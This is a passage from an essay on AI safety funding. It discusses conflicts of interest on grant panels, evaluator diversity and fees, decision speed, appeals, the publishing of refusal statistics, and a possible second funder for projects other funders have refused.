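Only four of the nine organisations on the panel are publicly named, and at least one of them, the safety research group FAR.AI, has an interest in how SFF spends its money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists SFF among FAR.AI's principal supporters, so the group might be asked about a competitor for the same funds. SFF can't easily avoid such conflicts, because the organisations that understand a project best tend to do similar work. But it could name every panel member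 and require those with a direct interest to abstain.

Lightcone Commons has chosen 15 evaluators, including some with opposing views. Richard Ngo and Nate Soares, for example, disagreed about publishing interpretability research. But the platform copies most features of the S-process, so Soares presumably can't stop a project that Ngo wants to fund unless the funder listens to Soares. Lightcone also charges 5 percent on top of each grant, or about $2.25 million on the $45 million it expects to distribute in its first round.

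Several funders have set deadlines, which are easiest to meet for small grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, decides on grants of up to $20,000 in an average of five days. Schmidt Sciences, which funds academic research, was due to decide on two AI safety calls in summer 2026 but had announced no awards by November. A fast decision spares applicants months of uncertainty, but a reviewer with five days could easily miss the reading method's effect on training costs.

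None of these funders seems to offer a formal appeal. SFF came closest, passing on anonymous comments and allowing one round of follow-up questions, according to the head of the Center for AI Policy. Letting every rejected applicant appeal would take up a lot of reviewers' time. A Manifund programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in 2026 and funded 33. If a quarter of the other 548 had appealed, and each appeal had taken two hours, one person would have needed about seven weeks to hear them. It would take less time to allow appeals only when a reviewer refused a project because of expected harm. Those appeals could go to someone with a different threat model.

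The same programme has published figures on refusals without embarrassing anyone, which shows that a funder can do so. It screened out 143 applications, and its reviewers endorsed 91. At least 58 of the endorsed projects received nothing, presumably because the programme had only $1 million to give. It could also report how many projects it refused as harmful. A fund with few applicants would need to combine several rounds before publishing that number, since a count of one might identify the team.

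Mistaken refusals would still stand unless someone else had money to reverse them. As in the earlier example of two funders, a second funder that knew about the refusals and demanded stronger evidence could fund some of the good projects that had been refused, along with a few harmful ones. No funder appears to have set money aside for this. Lightcone Commons comes close, because it imports applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, presumably including some that those programmes turned down.

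A fund for refused projects would also have to keep rejected teams from simply finding the reviewer most likely to approve them. If Tom had refused the reading method and the application then went to Ruth, she would approve it. With the applicant's consent, Tom could give her his reasons, and the fund could require her to answer them in writing before it paid. She might still disagree with him about how much a lost month matters, but she would have to check his estimate that the method loses six months.
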